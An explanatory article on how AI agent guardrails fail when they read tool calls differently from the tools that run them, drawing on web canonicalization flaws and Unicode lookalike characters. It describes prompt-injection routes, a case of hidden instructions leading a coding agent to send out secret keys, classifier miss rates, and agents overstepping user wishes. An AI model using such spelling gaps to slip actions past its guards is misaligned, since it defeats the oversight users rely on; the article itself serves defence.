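# Input normalization failures in AI agent guardrails

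## What a guard reads and what a tool executes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a shell that runs commands, a file editor or a web browser. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, open a file or fetch a page, and ordinary software carries out the request. Some requests would delete files or send passwords to strangers, so developers add guards that run before the tools do. A guard is any check that decides whether an agent's input or proposed action may proceed.

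An input normalization failure happens when the guard reads text differently from the tool or model that receives it. Most things a computer handles can be written in several valid ways, and a guard that recognizes only one can approve or refuse the wrong thing even when it applies its rules correctly. Web servers had the same problem long before agents existed, but in an agent a language model writes the text, partly from material that strangers wrote.

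### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run a project's tests, and the model proposes the shell command `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the tests and stops them if they take longer than 30 seconds. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the loop around such a call. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, and the application executes it and sends back the output. The model then answers or makes another call. The text changes form several times inside that loop.

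1. *Extraction.* The model emits one stream of text in which special markup separates the tool call from reasoning and prose, and serving software has to find the call. vLLM, an open-source engine for running models, has separate parsers for separate model families. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling & Reasoning Parsing* notes "subtle behavioral differences" between the parsers of vLLM and two other engines, so the same raw output need not give the same call everywhere.
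2. *Decoding.* The arguments arrive as a string in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the application decodes them. In JSON a backslash followed by the letter n stands for a line break. A check on the undecoded string would find two characters where the tool gets one.
3. *Rewriting.* Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users install hooks, small programs of their own that run at set points. Anthropic documents a field with which a hook can replace a tool's arguments before the tool runs. Any check that ran before the replacement examined text that the tool will never receive.
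4. *Splitting and stripping.* Before it compares a command with the user's rules, Claude Code cuts compound commands at separators such as `&&` and removes a fixed set of wrappers, programs that merely start another program. Anthropic lists `timeout` among them. The rules therefore meet `npm test`, and a rule that allows `npm test` matches.
5. *Execution.* The shell gets the line with `timeout` still in it. It splits the line into words by its own grammar and fills in variables and wildcards. The program it starts then interprets its own arguments, and the operating system works out which file each name refers to.

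The guard is only one of several programs that interpret the text. Their different interpretations do no harm here, because a permitted test run is still permitted when it has a time limit.

### Three kinds of guard

Step 4 describes a rule matcher, a guard that compares text with written patterns such as allow and deny lists. Claude Code tries deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Its shell rules match command text. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the company's coding agent, Codex, instead compares a rule with the argument list, the sequence of separate words that the operating system receives when it starts a program. If a script consists only of plain words joined by simple operators, Codex splits it and judges each command separately. If the script contains variables, wildcards, redirections or control flow, Codex applies the rules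 to the whole script as a single item, without trying to interpret it.

Both designs miss equivalent commands. OpenAI gives the example of a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule does not match when an option naming the repository comes between `pr` and `view`, though the command does the same thing. Even a single product can rewrite some inputs before matching and leave others unchanged. Claude Code converts common aliases of commands in PowerShell, the Windows shell, to their full names, so one rule covers both. For rules on other tool parameters, Anthropic says it compares the literal value "before any normalization", so a rule naming the model alias `opus` does not match that model's full identifier.

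A classifier is a guard model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides, in place of the user, whether to approve tool calls that the fixed rules have not already settled. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because hostile text enters through them. As a result, if the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the identifier in a query result or made it up.

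The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would do, regardless of how its text looks, so its judgment is an estimate that can be wrong. In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them obfuscated, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes. The 17% is a poor guide to normalization failures because, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

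The remaining kind is the human approval prompt, which passes a decision to a person instead of allowing or denying automatically. This is called escalation. The person sees a rendering on a screen, typically a short description and the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. It also describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one prompt per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier refused 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on code that wasn't theirs, which may have made them careless. But the dangerous command was in plain view, and people would probably do no better with a disguised one.

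### When an approval protects

Normalization, or canonicalization, means rewriting equivalent inputs into one agreed form, called the canonical form. For example, "5 December 2026" and "Dec 5, 2026" both become 2026-12-05, so a simple comparison can match them.

Normalization deals with different spellings of one thing. A parser differential is a related fault in which two programs read identical text as different structures. The idea comes from language-theoretic security, a school of research that traces many vulnerabilities to how programs recognize their input. *CBCL* (2026) recounts that Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman demonstrated such attacks on X.509, the certificate system behind secure websites. For simple enough formats, a computer can determine whether two parsers ever interpret the same input differently. *Certified Splitting* (2026) proves this for rules that split text into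 tokens, provided regular expressions can describe the tokens, and its procedure produces such an input whenever one exists. The problem is much harder for shell commands, because their meaning also depends on variables and files outside the text.

Now the condition that a guard has to meet. Let $s$ be the input, $G(s)$ the guard's reading of it and $T(s)$ the tool's reading. Write $A(G(s))$ for the set of effects that the guard's approval covers, and $E(T(s),\sigma)$ for the effects that follow when the tool acts on $T(s)$ while the machine is in state $\sigma$ (its files, links and settings). The guard is sound if, for every $s$ that it approves,

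$$E(T(s),\sigma)\subseteq A(G(s)).$$

Every effect the tool has must fall within what the guard approved. Li (2026) formalized a similar requirement for shell commands in *ParseGap*.

The two readings need not be identical. In the test-run example, $T(s)$ includes a time limit and $G(s)$ does not, but the inclusion still holds. Even identical readings may not be enough, because $\sigma$ can change in the check-to-use gap, the interval between the check and the action. The condition also doesn't cover inputs that the guard refuses, so a guard that refuses everything is sound but useless.

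### A needless refusal, and the same mistake reversed

A user keeps a diary in the folder `/home/ana/diary` and writes a rule that allows the agent to read `notes/today.txt`. The guard compares names character by character and refuses any request that does not match the rule exactly. While working in the diary folder, the agent asks to read `./notes/today.txt`. The prefix `./` means "starting from the current folder", so the tool would open the same file. But the guard refuses the request because the prefix adds two characters that are not in the rule.

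In the notation above, $G(s)$ is the 17-character string and $T(s)$ is the file `/home/ana/diary/notes/today.txt`. The error delays the user by a few seconds and may annoy them. Resolving both the rule and the request to full paths before comparing them fixes this. Both become `/home/ana/diary/notes/today.txt`, and the guard approves the request.

If Ana instead *forbids* the agent to read that file and allows everything else, the same name comparison still fails to match an equivalent spelling, but a failed match now means approval. The guard approves the request as a read of some other, permitted file, and the tool opens the forbidden one. That effect lies outside $A(G(s))$, and the result is an over-allow, an approval of an action that the policy forbids. With an allow list, the same comparison failure only causes inconvenience by blocking a permitted action.

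Allow rules can also permit too much when the text matches but the tool acts on something else, as can happen with a symbolic link, a file name that redirects to another file. In Claude Code, an allow rule therefore applies only if both the requested path and the file it leads to match, while a deny rule applies if either does. But for shell commands, Anthropic warns that a deny rule catches the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For restrictions that must hold, it points users to the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process regardless of the text that launched it.

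### Why the guard must expect hostile input

A guard can reasonably rely on the form that the model usually writes only if unusual spellings are accidental. Prompt injection lets an attacker cause them deliberately. The attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Models are vulnerable to this because they receive trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens.

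*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, assumes an adversary who controls or influences web pages, documents, repository content or tool outputs. The adversary needs no access to the model's internals or prior foothold in the guard. A paragraph in a project's documentation or a message in an inbox is enough. The agent reads it and the model composes a tool call under its influence, so the attacker has partly shaped the string $s$ that reaches the guard. The attacker can then look for a spelling that $G$ and $T$ interpret differently. The model doesn't have to obey a planted instruction, because, as the paper points out, hostile data can also do damage by ending up in a tool's arguments, for instance when the agent copies a file name or an address from a page.

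How often injections succeed depends heavily on the product. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on agent versions current in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% in Codex's automatic review mode and 19.03% with full access. The testers tuned these attacks on an older Claude model and fixed them before the test, so the zero is weak evidence of how the Claude models would hold up against an attacker who keeps adapting. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* tells users to treat web results as untrusted even when they come from the company's own pre-built index. Codex's automatic reviewer is also meant to fail closed, blocking an action when it cannot complete its analysis, for example because the reviewer's answer does not parse.

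### Correct readings of a bad policy

A guard can read a request correctly and still approve something dangerous. The soundness condition compares the tool's effects with what the guard approved; whether the guard should have approved such effects is a matter of policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes these failures by who made the mistake. An administrator who writes an overly permissive policy violates least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. A developer whose guard fails to validate a request correctly violates complete mediation, the principle that every request must be checked against the policy.

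In one of the paper's case studies, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through a network diagnostic command, which Claude Code's allow list let run without approval. The paper classes this as a failure of least privilege and information flow control, not of complete mediation. The guard identified the command correctly, but the command should not have been on the allow list.

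Users write broad allow rules of their own. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an interpreter will run whatever program it gets. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside so that the commands still reach the classifier. Normalization would not help here, since the rules already permit every spelling of the command. Some cases are less clear, because a user who allows a program by name may not know what its less familiar options can do.

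## What web security learned about canonicalization

A web server has to make much the same decision as an agent's file guard. When a visitor requests a file by name, the server should open it only if the name leads somewhere inside the website's folders. In October 2000, Microsoft announced that visitors could make its web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), open files outside those folders and often run them. IIS checked for such requests, but did so before it had finished decoding the name. Web developers learned from this flaw and others like it to decode names before validating them.

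### The IIS flaw of 2000

Web addresses may contain only a limited set of characters. A browser replaces any other character with one or more escapes, each of which represents one byte as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. A space, for example, becomes `%20`. The server has to turn the bytes back into characters before it can look for a file.

In a file path, two dots in place of a folder name mean the parent folder, so a request with enough of them can reach files outside the website. IIS checked the path for such steps and refused them, but it did so before decoding certain unusual byte sequences, some of which turned into the slashes that separate folder names. The check therefore missed steps whose slashes were still encoded. In the notation of the soundness condition, $G(s)$ was a harmless name inside the website and $T(s)$ was a file outside it.

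In bulletin MS00-078, Microsoft (2000) reported that attackers who knew a file's name and location could reach it if it was on the same drive as the website. Their requests ran under the account that IIS used for anonymous visitors. This account had few rights inside the website, but it belonged to two groups that could run most operating system commands by default, so an attacker could delete files, or upload a program and run it. Regardless of how IIS interpreted the address, file permissions still limited the damage, and a website on its own drive exposed nothing on the other drives.

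The patch Microsoft had issued in August with bulletin MS00-057 already closed the hole. Microsoft (2000) had released it to fix a much smaller fault, in which IIS found the right file for certain malformed addresses but took its permissions from a folder higher up. Microsoft regarded the two vulnerabilities as completely different, with different causes, but the patch also fixed the October flaw by treating the malformed address as invalid. This is a point in favour of correcting how a program reads its input rather than adding a pattern for each known attack, because the August patch stopped an attack that Microsoft had not yet heard of. Administrators who had skipped the patch because the August flaw looked minor left their servers open to the critical flaw found in October.

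Microsoft later had to reissue a different bulletin because that bulletin's IIS 5.0 patch reopened the MS00-078 vulnerability on servers where administrators had already fixed it.

Microsoft also told administrators they could find past attacks by searching the server's log for successful requests that contained a step to the parent folder, since no such request should succeed. So the log apparently held the decoded path that the check should have examined. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0044*, a current secure-coding rule for Python, includes a faulty program with the same arrangement. The program searches the raw text for signs of an attack and normalizes the text only to log it.

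### Overlong UTF-8

The unusual byte sequences were overlong forms of ordinary characters. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes, uses one to four bytes per character, which hold 7, 11, 16 or 21 bits of the character's number. The letter A is number 65, or 1000001 in binary, which fits exactly into the one-byte form. Adding four zeros in front makes it fill the two-byte form, much like writing 65 as 0065. A lenient decoder ignores the zeros and returns an A. It does the same with the three-byte and four-byte forms, so a filter that compares bytes and checks only for the one-byte form misses the other three.

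At the time of the IIS flaw, the Unicode standard forbade programs to produce overlong forms but not to interpret them. Version 3.1, released in 2001, forbade both, so every character now has exactly one valid byte sequence. Filter authors no longer have to know the overlong forms, provided that every decoder behind the filter obeys the standard. If a decoder might not, the guard can reject text that contains an invalid sequence.

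The ban applies only to bytes. Unicode still has several valid character sequences for many accented letters, and programs that convert between them can reintroduce the old problem. In *Unicode*, Ullrich (2025) advises against converting a string after it has passed validation, but notes that on some platforms, inserting text into a database can cause an unintended conversion.

### Decoding twice

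In May 2001 Microsoft announced another hole in IIS with a similar effect. When a visitor asked to run a program on the server, IIS decoded the request, checked the result, and then needlessly decoded it again (Microsoft, 2001).

The name `blue%2520sky` contains `%25`, the escape for the percent sign, so one decoding pass yields `blue%20sky` and a second yields `blue sky`. A check that forbids spaces finds none after the first pass, but the server then uses a name that contains one. If $D$ stands for one decoding pass and $s$ for the requested name, IIS checked $D(s)$ and acted on $D(D(s))$. These are equal for most requests because the first pass leaves nothing to decode, which may be why the extra pass went unnoticed.

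Microsoft's patch moved the security checks so that they ran after all the translation steps. Under this rule, no decoding may happen after the check. That is stricter than "decode, then validate", which IIS had in a sense followed.

A guard has to decode input exactly as many times as the receiver does. If it keeps decoding until the text stops changing, it may check a different file from the one the tool will open, which is the same mismatch that decoding too few times causes. For example, a file can be named `blue%20sky`. If the tool decodes the encoded name once and the guard decodes it twice, the tool opens `blue%20sky` but the guard checks `blue sky`.

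### The rule in catalogues and standards

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. One entry, *CWE-180*, covers validating input before canonicalizing it. Its example is a Java program that accepts a path if the text begins with the name of a safe folder, and resolves the path only afterwards. The program therefore accepts a path that begins with that folder and then leads back out of it. The corrected program resolves the path first and then checks the result.

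The corrected program still has a weakness because it resolves the path twice, once for the comparison and once for the value it returns. If someone changes a symbolic link in between, the program returns a path it never checked. Storing the first result would remove this small check-to-use gap.

MITRE's *CWE-174* covers decoding the same data twice, which can defeat any protection that operates between the two passes. Besides advice on the order of steps, the entry recommends not basing decisions on a resource's name if the resource can have other names. A guard that compares the identity of the opened file is unaffected by different spellings of its path, but it has to open the file first.

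The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements for testing web applications. OWASP's *ASVS Index* puts "Encoding and Sanitization Architecture" at the front of version 5.0, and the first requirement in that section, 1.1.1, is the current form of the rule. An application must decode input into a canonical form only once, only where it expects encoded data, and before validation or any other processing. Under the second condition, an application that does not expect encoded file names should leave the name of the file `blue%20sky` unchanged.

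The American military's checklist for application security has a similar item, which STIG Viewer's *The application must protect from canonical representation vulnerabilities* (2025) reproduces with a severity of "medium". This class of flaw once let attackers run commands on web servers, but the rating has to cover every application with the weakness, and in most of them the consequences are milder.

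### When the guard and the receiver are separate programs

In both IIS cases, one company wrote the check and the code that opened the file, so it could put them in the right order. The developers of a network monitor don't have that control, because the monitor inspects traffic on its way to other people's computers. It raises an alarm when it detects an attack, but it has to rely on assumptions about how each computer will interpret the traffic.

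Ptacek and Newsham showed in 1998 that network monitors were bad at guessing how the receiving computer would interpret a message. Networks split messages into packets, which the receiver puts back together, and operating systems differ in how they handle irregular ones. If two fragments overlap and contain different data, for example, some systems keep the earlier data and others the later. A monitor that accepts a packet the receiver discards, or discards one the receiver accepts, reconstructs a different message. They tested four leading commercial monitors, and all four failed.

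MITRE's *CWE-436*, on interpretation conflict, uses this work as its first example. In such a conflict, one product handles input differently from another and acts incorrectly because it relies on a wrong model of the other's state. MITRE files the class under improper interaction between "correctly-behaving entities". A program that validates too early (CWE-180) has a bug that its own developers can find, but in an interpretation conflict each program may be defensible when examined alone. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, give this as one reason parser differentials have been little studied, and add that it is hard to isolate a parser from the code around it and harder to prove two parsers equivalent. The October 2026 edition of the catalogue has a narrower class for parser differentials, CWE-1471, under CWE-436.

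The two kinds of error often occur together. GCVE's *CWE-436*, a public vulnerability listing, has 289 entries under interpretation conflict. One from September 2026 concerns fast-uri, a library for handling web addresses, which made the same mistake IIS had made 26 years earlier. When fast-uri read an email link, it compared each field name with a list of reserved names while the name was still percent-encoded, and decoded the name only when storing it. The count of 289 is a poor measure of how common such conflicts are, since it includes only published vulnerabilities assigned to this class.

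In 2001, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed a traffic normalizer that sits in front of both the network monitor and the protected computers and rewrites ambiguous packets. When two fragments overlap, it forwards only one version. The monitor and the computers then receive the same data, so it no longer matters which version each operating system would have kept.

Normalization creates problems of its own, and most of the paper is about them. The normalizer has to store the state of every connection, so an attacker can try to exhaust its memory. After a restart, it has no record of the connections already under way. Some of its corrections also change what the packets mean. For example, each packet carries a limit on how many routers it may pass, and a packet that expires between the monitor and its destination is seen only by the monitor. The normalizer can raise low limits to prevent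 this, but doing so interferes with traceroute, a common diagnostic tool that sends packets meant to expire. Speed was less of a problem. Based on a prototype that handled 100,000 packets a second in memory, the paper estimates that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a link of 100 megabits a second in both directions.

### Defining the valid inputs

Language-theoretic security addresses ambiguity in the input format itself, whereas a normalizer accepts the format and resolves the ambiguity afterward. Momot, Bratus and colleagues trace input-handling bugs to parser differentials and to insufficient recognition, in which the checks on an input cannot establish what the rest of the program assumes about it.

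The proposed fix has three steps. The developer first defines the valid inputs as a formal language $L$, a set of strings described by a grammar. The program then runs a parser $p$ over the whole input $s$ before doing anything else with it. If $s$ belongs to $L$, the parser returns a data structure $p(s)$, and otherwise it rejects the input. From then on, the program works only with $p(s)$, not the original text. Developers usually scatter checks through the program instead, each examining the part of the input that the next line of code needs, so the program has already acted on the first half of an input by the time a check finds that the second half is malformed.

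For a date field, $L$ might contain only strings of four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. The parser turns `2026-12-05` into the numbers 2026, 12 and 5 and rejects `Dec 5, 2026`. Later code compares these numbers instead of reading the string again, so it cannot split the string differently from the parser. The grammar also accepts 13 as a month, so the program has to check separately that the numbers form a valid date.

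The approach favours simple grammars because a computer can then check whether two parsers agree, as with the token-splitting rules described earlier. Agreement is harder to guarantee for more expressive formats. Context-free grammars, for example, allow the kind of nesting found in most programming languages, and no procedure can decide in every case whether two of them accept the same strings.

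This argument is persuasive for new formats but much less useful for old ones. Nobody can replace the grammar of the web or the Unix shell, and software that is stricter than its competitors loses users whose slightly malformed files used to work. Agent developers can apply the argument more easily than most because they design their own tools. A tool that takes a folder name and a search term as separate fields can have a very small grammar, but one that takes a shell command as a single string inherits the shell's grammar, even if the command is wrapped in simple JSON.

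### Web firewalls in 2025

A web application firewall stands between visitors and a website and blocks requests that match known attacks. In ordinary web security, it is the tool most similar to an agent's rule matcher, and it usually uses a different parser from the website's. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) measured how often this difference matters in *WAFFLED* by sending 373,670 automatically generated requests through five widely used firewalls to applications built with popular web frameworks. They never disguised the forbidden content, so any failure had to come from how the firewall read the structure around it.

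The study found 1,207 distinct bypasses, of which 557 involved JSON, 351 the multipart format used for file uploads, and 299 XML. A request counted only if the firewall let it through and the application then read the forbidden content. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted as bypasses, even though many were too damaged for any application to use. The total counts each pair of firewall and framework separately, so a single parsing fault can contribute several times. The abstract attributes the bypasses to all five firewalls, but the detailed results show none for Amazon's. The tests used default settings from around July 2024, and the vendors have since announced or made changes.

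Akhavani and colleagues built a defence called HTTP-Normalizer, which combines the network normalizer with the language-theoretic approach. It parses a request strictly according to the published grammar, stores the result in a data structure that cannot represent an invalid message, and writes a new request from it. The firewall and the application receive only this new request. The tool rejected 55 of 63 sample bypasses and rewrote the other 8, all of which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked.

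The result supports the principle, but the test was small. The tool handles only the multipart format, which leaves out 856 of the 1,207 bypasses. It accepted all the valid messages taken from three software projects' test suites, but real browsers and phone apps may send requests that break the grammar in harmless ways. The researchers did not measure how many of those requests the tool would refuse or how much time it adds. The absence of bypasses against Amazon's firewall may be more practical evidence, because that product is already in use.

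*HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) proposes that each web server in a chain add a record of how it processed the request. The next server compares that record with its own interpretation. This lets the servers keep their different parsers and still catch disagreements before they do damage.

### Repairing or refusing malformed input

MITRE's advice on double decoding allows either choice: reject input that does not conform to the specification, or transform it into something that does.

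Repairing irregular input makes most sense when the sender is legitimate and cannot change. The operator of a network normalizer cannot fix every computer that sends irregular packets, and dropping all those packets would break connections that had worked for years. Repair also gives the receiver an unambiguous text. If a guard instead passes on slightly irregular input unchanged, the receiver has to resolve the ambiguity.

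Repairing an input can create the text that the repair was meant to remove. Suppose a filter deletes every "cat" it finds. Given "cacatt", it deletes the "cat" inside, and the remaining letters spell "cat". A guard that repairs its input therefore has to check the repaired text and pass that text, not the original, to the tool.

If an input has no legitimate use, a program gains nothing by guessing what its sender meant and can reject it instead. Microsoft called treating the malformed IIS address as invalid "correct behavior". BoxLang's *Canonicalize*, the documentation for a decoding function in a programming language, advises treating data encoded more than once as an attack, because a normal user would not encode it that way. The function has a setting for restricting multiple encoding.

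It is hard to decide which inputs have no legitimate use. The day after Microsoft published the IIS bulletin, a system administrator named Lima reported to the Bugtraq security mailing list that his patched server refused valid web folders. The server rejected folders whose names ended like those of programs, such as `test.com`, but still accepted `test.aaa`. BoxLang's assumption about normal users is also doubtful for agents. A coding agent that writes a script containing a web address and sends the script as a JSON argument produces several layers of encoding in ordinary work.

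Rejecting malformed input generally works better for agents than it did for the web. A person can do little about an error caused by their browser's malformed request, but a model can read the error and rewrite the call in the accepted form, usually within seconds. The main drawback of a strict grammar is then one extra call. Error messages can also help an attacker who controls the model's input search for a spelling that passes, so a guard should describe the form it accepts and stop the agent after repeated refusals.

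### Rules that carry over to agents

The web's canonicalization rules assume that the receiver decodes its input in a fixed way. That holds for a file tool with a defined set of arguments. It holds less well for a shell, because how a shell interprets a command depends on variables and files. It hardly holds at all for another language model, which may decode text that no program was supposed to decode. Where the assumption holds, five rules apply with little change.

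1. Check a tool call in the last form it takes before the tool runs, after every decoding step and after any hook that can rewrite the arguments.
2. Decode as many times as the tool does, and only where the tool expects encoded text.
3. Give the tool the exact form that the guard approved. If the guard cleans up a copy and the tool gets the original, the cleaning has no effect.
4. Define the valid arguments as narrowly as the task permits, parse them completely, and refuse or escalate whatever does not parse.
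5. Keep a limit that does not depend on reading the text correctly. For IIS this was a separate drive and strict file permissions, and for an agent it is the sandbox.

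## Equivalent, lookalike and invisible characters

Even after a guard undoes every layer of encoding, it can make mistakes when comparing the resulting characters with a rule. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, allows some words to be written as more than one sequence of characters. It also includes thousands of characters that look like others and some that are invisible. A defence against one of these problems often does nothing about the others, so each needs its own.

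### One character, several spellings

Unicode assigns each character a number called its code point. Code points are usually written in hexadecimal after "U+", so the letter A, number 65, is U+0041. Programs normally test whether two strings are equal by comparing only these numbers.

The é in "café" can be a single code point (U+00E9) or a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which software draws over the preceding letter. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), also known as Unicode Standard Annex 15, calls the two sequences canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same abstract character and that software should display and treat them identically. The ohm sign and the Greek capital omega are also canonically equivalent.

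Compatibility equivalence is a weaker relation between sequences that represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently. For example, the single-character ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) is compatibility equivalent to f followed by i, and a superscript 5 is compatibility equivalent to an ordinary 5.

To test for either kind of equivalence, a program converts both strings to the same normalization form and then compares code points. The conversion first breaks every composite character into its parts, repeating this until no part can be broken down further. It then sorts the combining marks into a fixed order, because a string can store the dots above and below a letter in either order. NFD and NFKD stop there, while NFC and NFKC then recombine letters and marks where the standard provides a single character for the pair. In NFKD and NFKC, the first step also breaks up compatibility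 characters such as the ligature.

| Stored text | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point, U+00E9 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| e with a combining accent, U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| Ligature ﬁ, U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
| Cyrillic а, U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 |

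All four forms leave ASCII, the 128 characters of basic English text, unchanged, so they don't alter most shell commands. Since Unicode 4.1, the Consortium has guaranteed that a string normalizes the same way in every version that includes all its characters. A guard and a tool built on different releases should therefore normalize a string the same way unless it contains characters that one release lacks.

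Joining two strings that are each in NFC can produce one that is not. For example, if the first ends in e and the second begins with a combining accent, NFC would merge the letter and the accent. So if a tool builds a file name from a title and a suffix, the guard has to normalize the finished name, even if it has already normalized both parts.

### Choosing a form

NFC and NFD work equally well for comparison if both sides use the same one. The K forms, NFKC and NFKD, match more variants of a character but can discard meaningful differences, such as by turning 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium says they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and likens them to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps in finding a word but alters the text.

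A guard can avoid the damage by checking whether a string is already in NFKC instead of converting it. If a file name or account name is not, the guard rejects it and prompts the model for a plain spelling. The tool then gets exactly the string that the guard approved. For the body of a document, where superscripts and ligatures are legitimate, the guard can search an NFKC copy for forbidden words and leave the original unchanged.

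Whatever form the guard uses, its rules for which strings count as the same must also match the receiver's. Most Linux file systems compare names byte by byte, so a folder can hold two files called "café", one for each spelling. A guard that merges the spellings may approve a request for one file because of a rule about the other. Users once lost data through the opposite mismatch, when Apple's OS X normalized the names of files that came from the file-sharing programs Netatalk and Samba, and the programs no longer recognized the files as their own.

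A guard cannot always determine whether two spellings are equivalent. Some email servers treat Mark@ and mark@ at the same domain as one mailbox and others treat them as two, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) points out that clients have no way to query a server for its rule. A guard for an agent that sends email does better to compare an address with the exact spelling in the user's contacts than to guess whether two spellings reach the same mailbox.

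### Lookalikes and the skeleton algorithm

The Cyrillic letter in the table is a confusable, a character that looks like another but has a different code point. No normalization form merges it with the Latin a, because equivalence depends on which character a code point represents, not on its shape. The Latin capital H and the Cyrillic capital Н also look alike, but their lowercase forms are h and н. If normalization merged the capitals, a program could no longer lowercase a Russian word correctly.

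*Unicode Security Mechanisms*, also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, handles confusables with a separate table. The table assigns many characters a prototype, a sequence of one or more characters that stands for everything of that shape. The prototype of œ, for instance, is o followed by e. An algorithm uses the table to turn a string into a skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal:

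$$X\cong Y \iff \mathrm{skeleton}(X)=\mathrm{skeleton}(Y).$$

For text that runs from left to right, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. Remove the characters that Unicode classes as default-ignorable, which normally have no visible shape of their own.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character that the table does not list stays as it is.
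4. Convert the result to NFD again, since the replacements may have left it out of order.

The standard's example is the word "scope" and a lookalike string of five Cyrillic letters (U+0455, U+0441, U+043E, U+0440 and U+0435). The first two steps change neither string. The third step replaces the Cyrillic letters with Latin s, c, o, p and e, and leaves the Latin string unchanged. The skeletons are now equal, so the strings are confusable even though they share no code points.

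Computers store Hebrew and Arabic text in reading order, but display software lays it out from right to left, so two strings with differently ordered characters can look alike. The algorithm therefore first puts the characters into display order. It then moves combining marks back behind their letters and replaces characters such as brackets with their mirror images where the display would do so. The result can depend on the direction of the surrounding paragraph. One pair of strings in the standard looks identical in a left-to-right paragraph but plainly different in a right-to-left one. A guard that tests whether a person could misread a command should therefore assume the same paragraph direction as the actual approval prompt.

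### Why a skeleton is only for comparison

The table maps the digit 1 to a lowercase letter l, because the two are hard to tell apart in many fonts. The skeleton of `notes1.txt` is therefore `notesl.txt`. A tool that used the skeleton as the filename would open the wrong file or none. The Unicode Consortium says skeletons are for internal comparison and that programs should not use them to normalize identifiers.

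Approval should require an exact match, not just equal skeletons. If a rule allows `notes1.txt` and the guard compares skeletons, it will also approve `notesl.txt`, which is an over-allow. Skeletons are useful for detecting lookalikes. When a name has the same skeleton as a known name but different code points, the guard can refuse it or escalate, and show the person both names with the differing characters marked.

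Stored skeletons also go out of date, because the table changes between versions and the Consortium guarantees stability only for normalization. Programs can exchange skeletons only if they use the same version, and they must recompute every stored skeleton after an update. Both standards are now at version 18.0.0, dated August 2026. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists no significant changes to the normalization annex and only small clarifications to the text of the security standard. The confusables data changed more. The Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* describes corrections and additions from a large backlog of public suggestions, and the removal of lines that the algorithm never used.

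The confusables table and NFKC can convert the same character differently. NFKC turns the long s of old printing (ſ) into s, the letter it represents, while the table turns it into f, the letter it resembles. The developer paultendo counted 31 such conflicts in a version of the table before 18.0, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Because the order of the two tools can change the result, a guard that uses both has to apply them in the same order to the rule and the request.

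### Checking scripts and digits

The skeleton test needs a known name to compare with. For an unfamiliar name, the guard can check whether all the letters come from one script. The standard does this by listing the scripts that use each character and taking the intersection of the lists. If no script is common to all the characters, the string is mixed. For example, "Circle" written with three Cyrillic letters and the rest Latin fails this check.

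"Circle" written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes passes a single-script check because all its letters are Cyrillic. "Circle" written in Unicode's mathematical letters also passes, because the standard counts those letters as common to all scripts. NFKC turns the mathematical letters into ordinary ones but leaves the Cyrillic unchanged, and only the skeleton comparison links the Cyrillic string to the English word.

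Digits need a similar check. The Bengali digit four (৪) closely resembles an 8, so a person who approves a command containing it may think they are approving eight of something. Python accepts the decimal digits of any script and converts this one to 4. The standard's test flags a string that mixes digits from different number systems. A lone Bengali digit passes that test, so a field that expects a number should accept only the digits 0 to 9.

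### What a lookup table changed in one test

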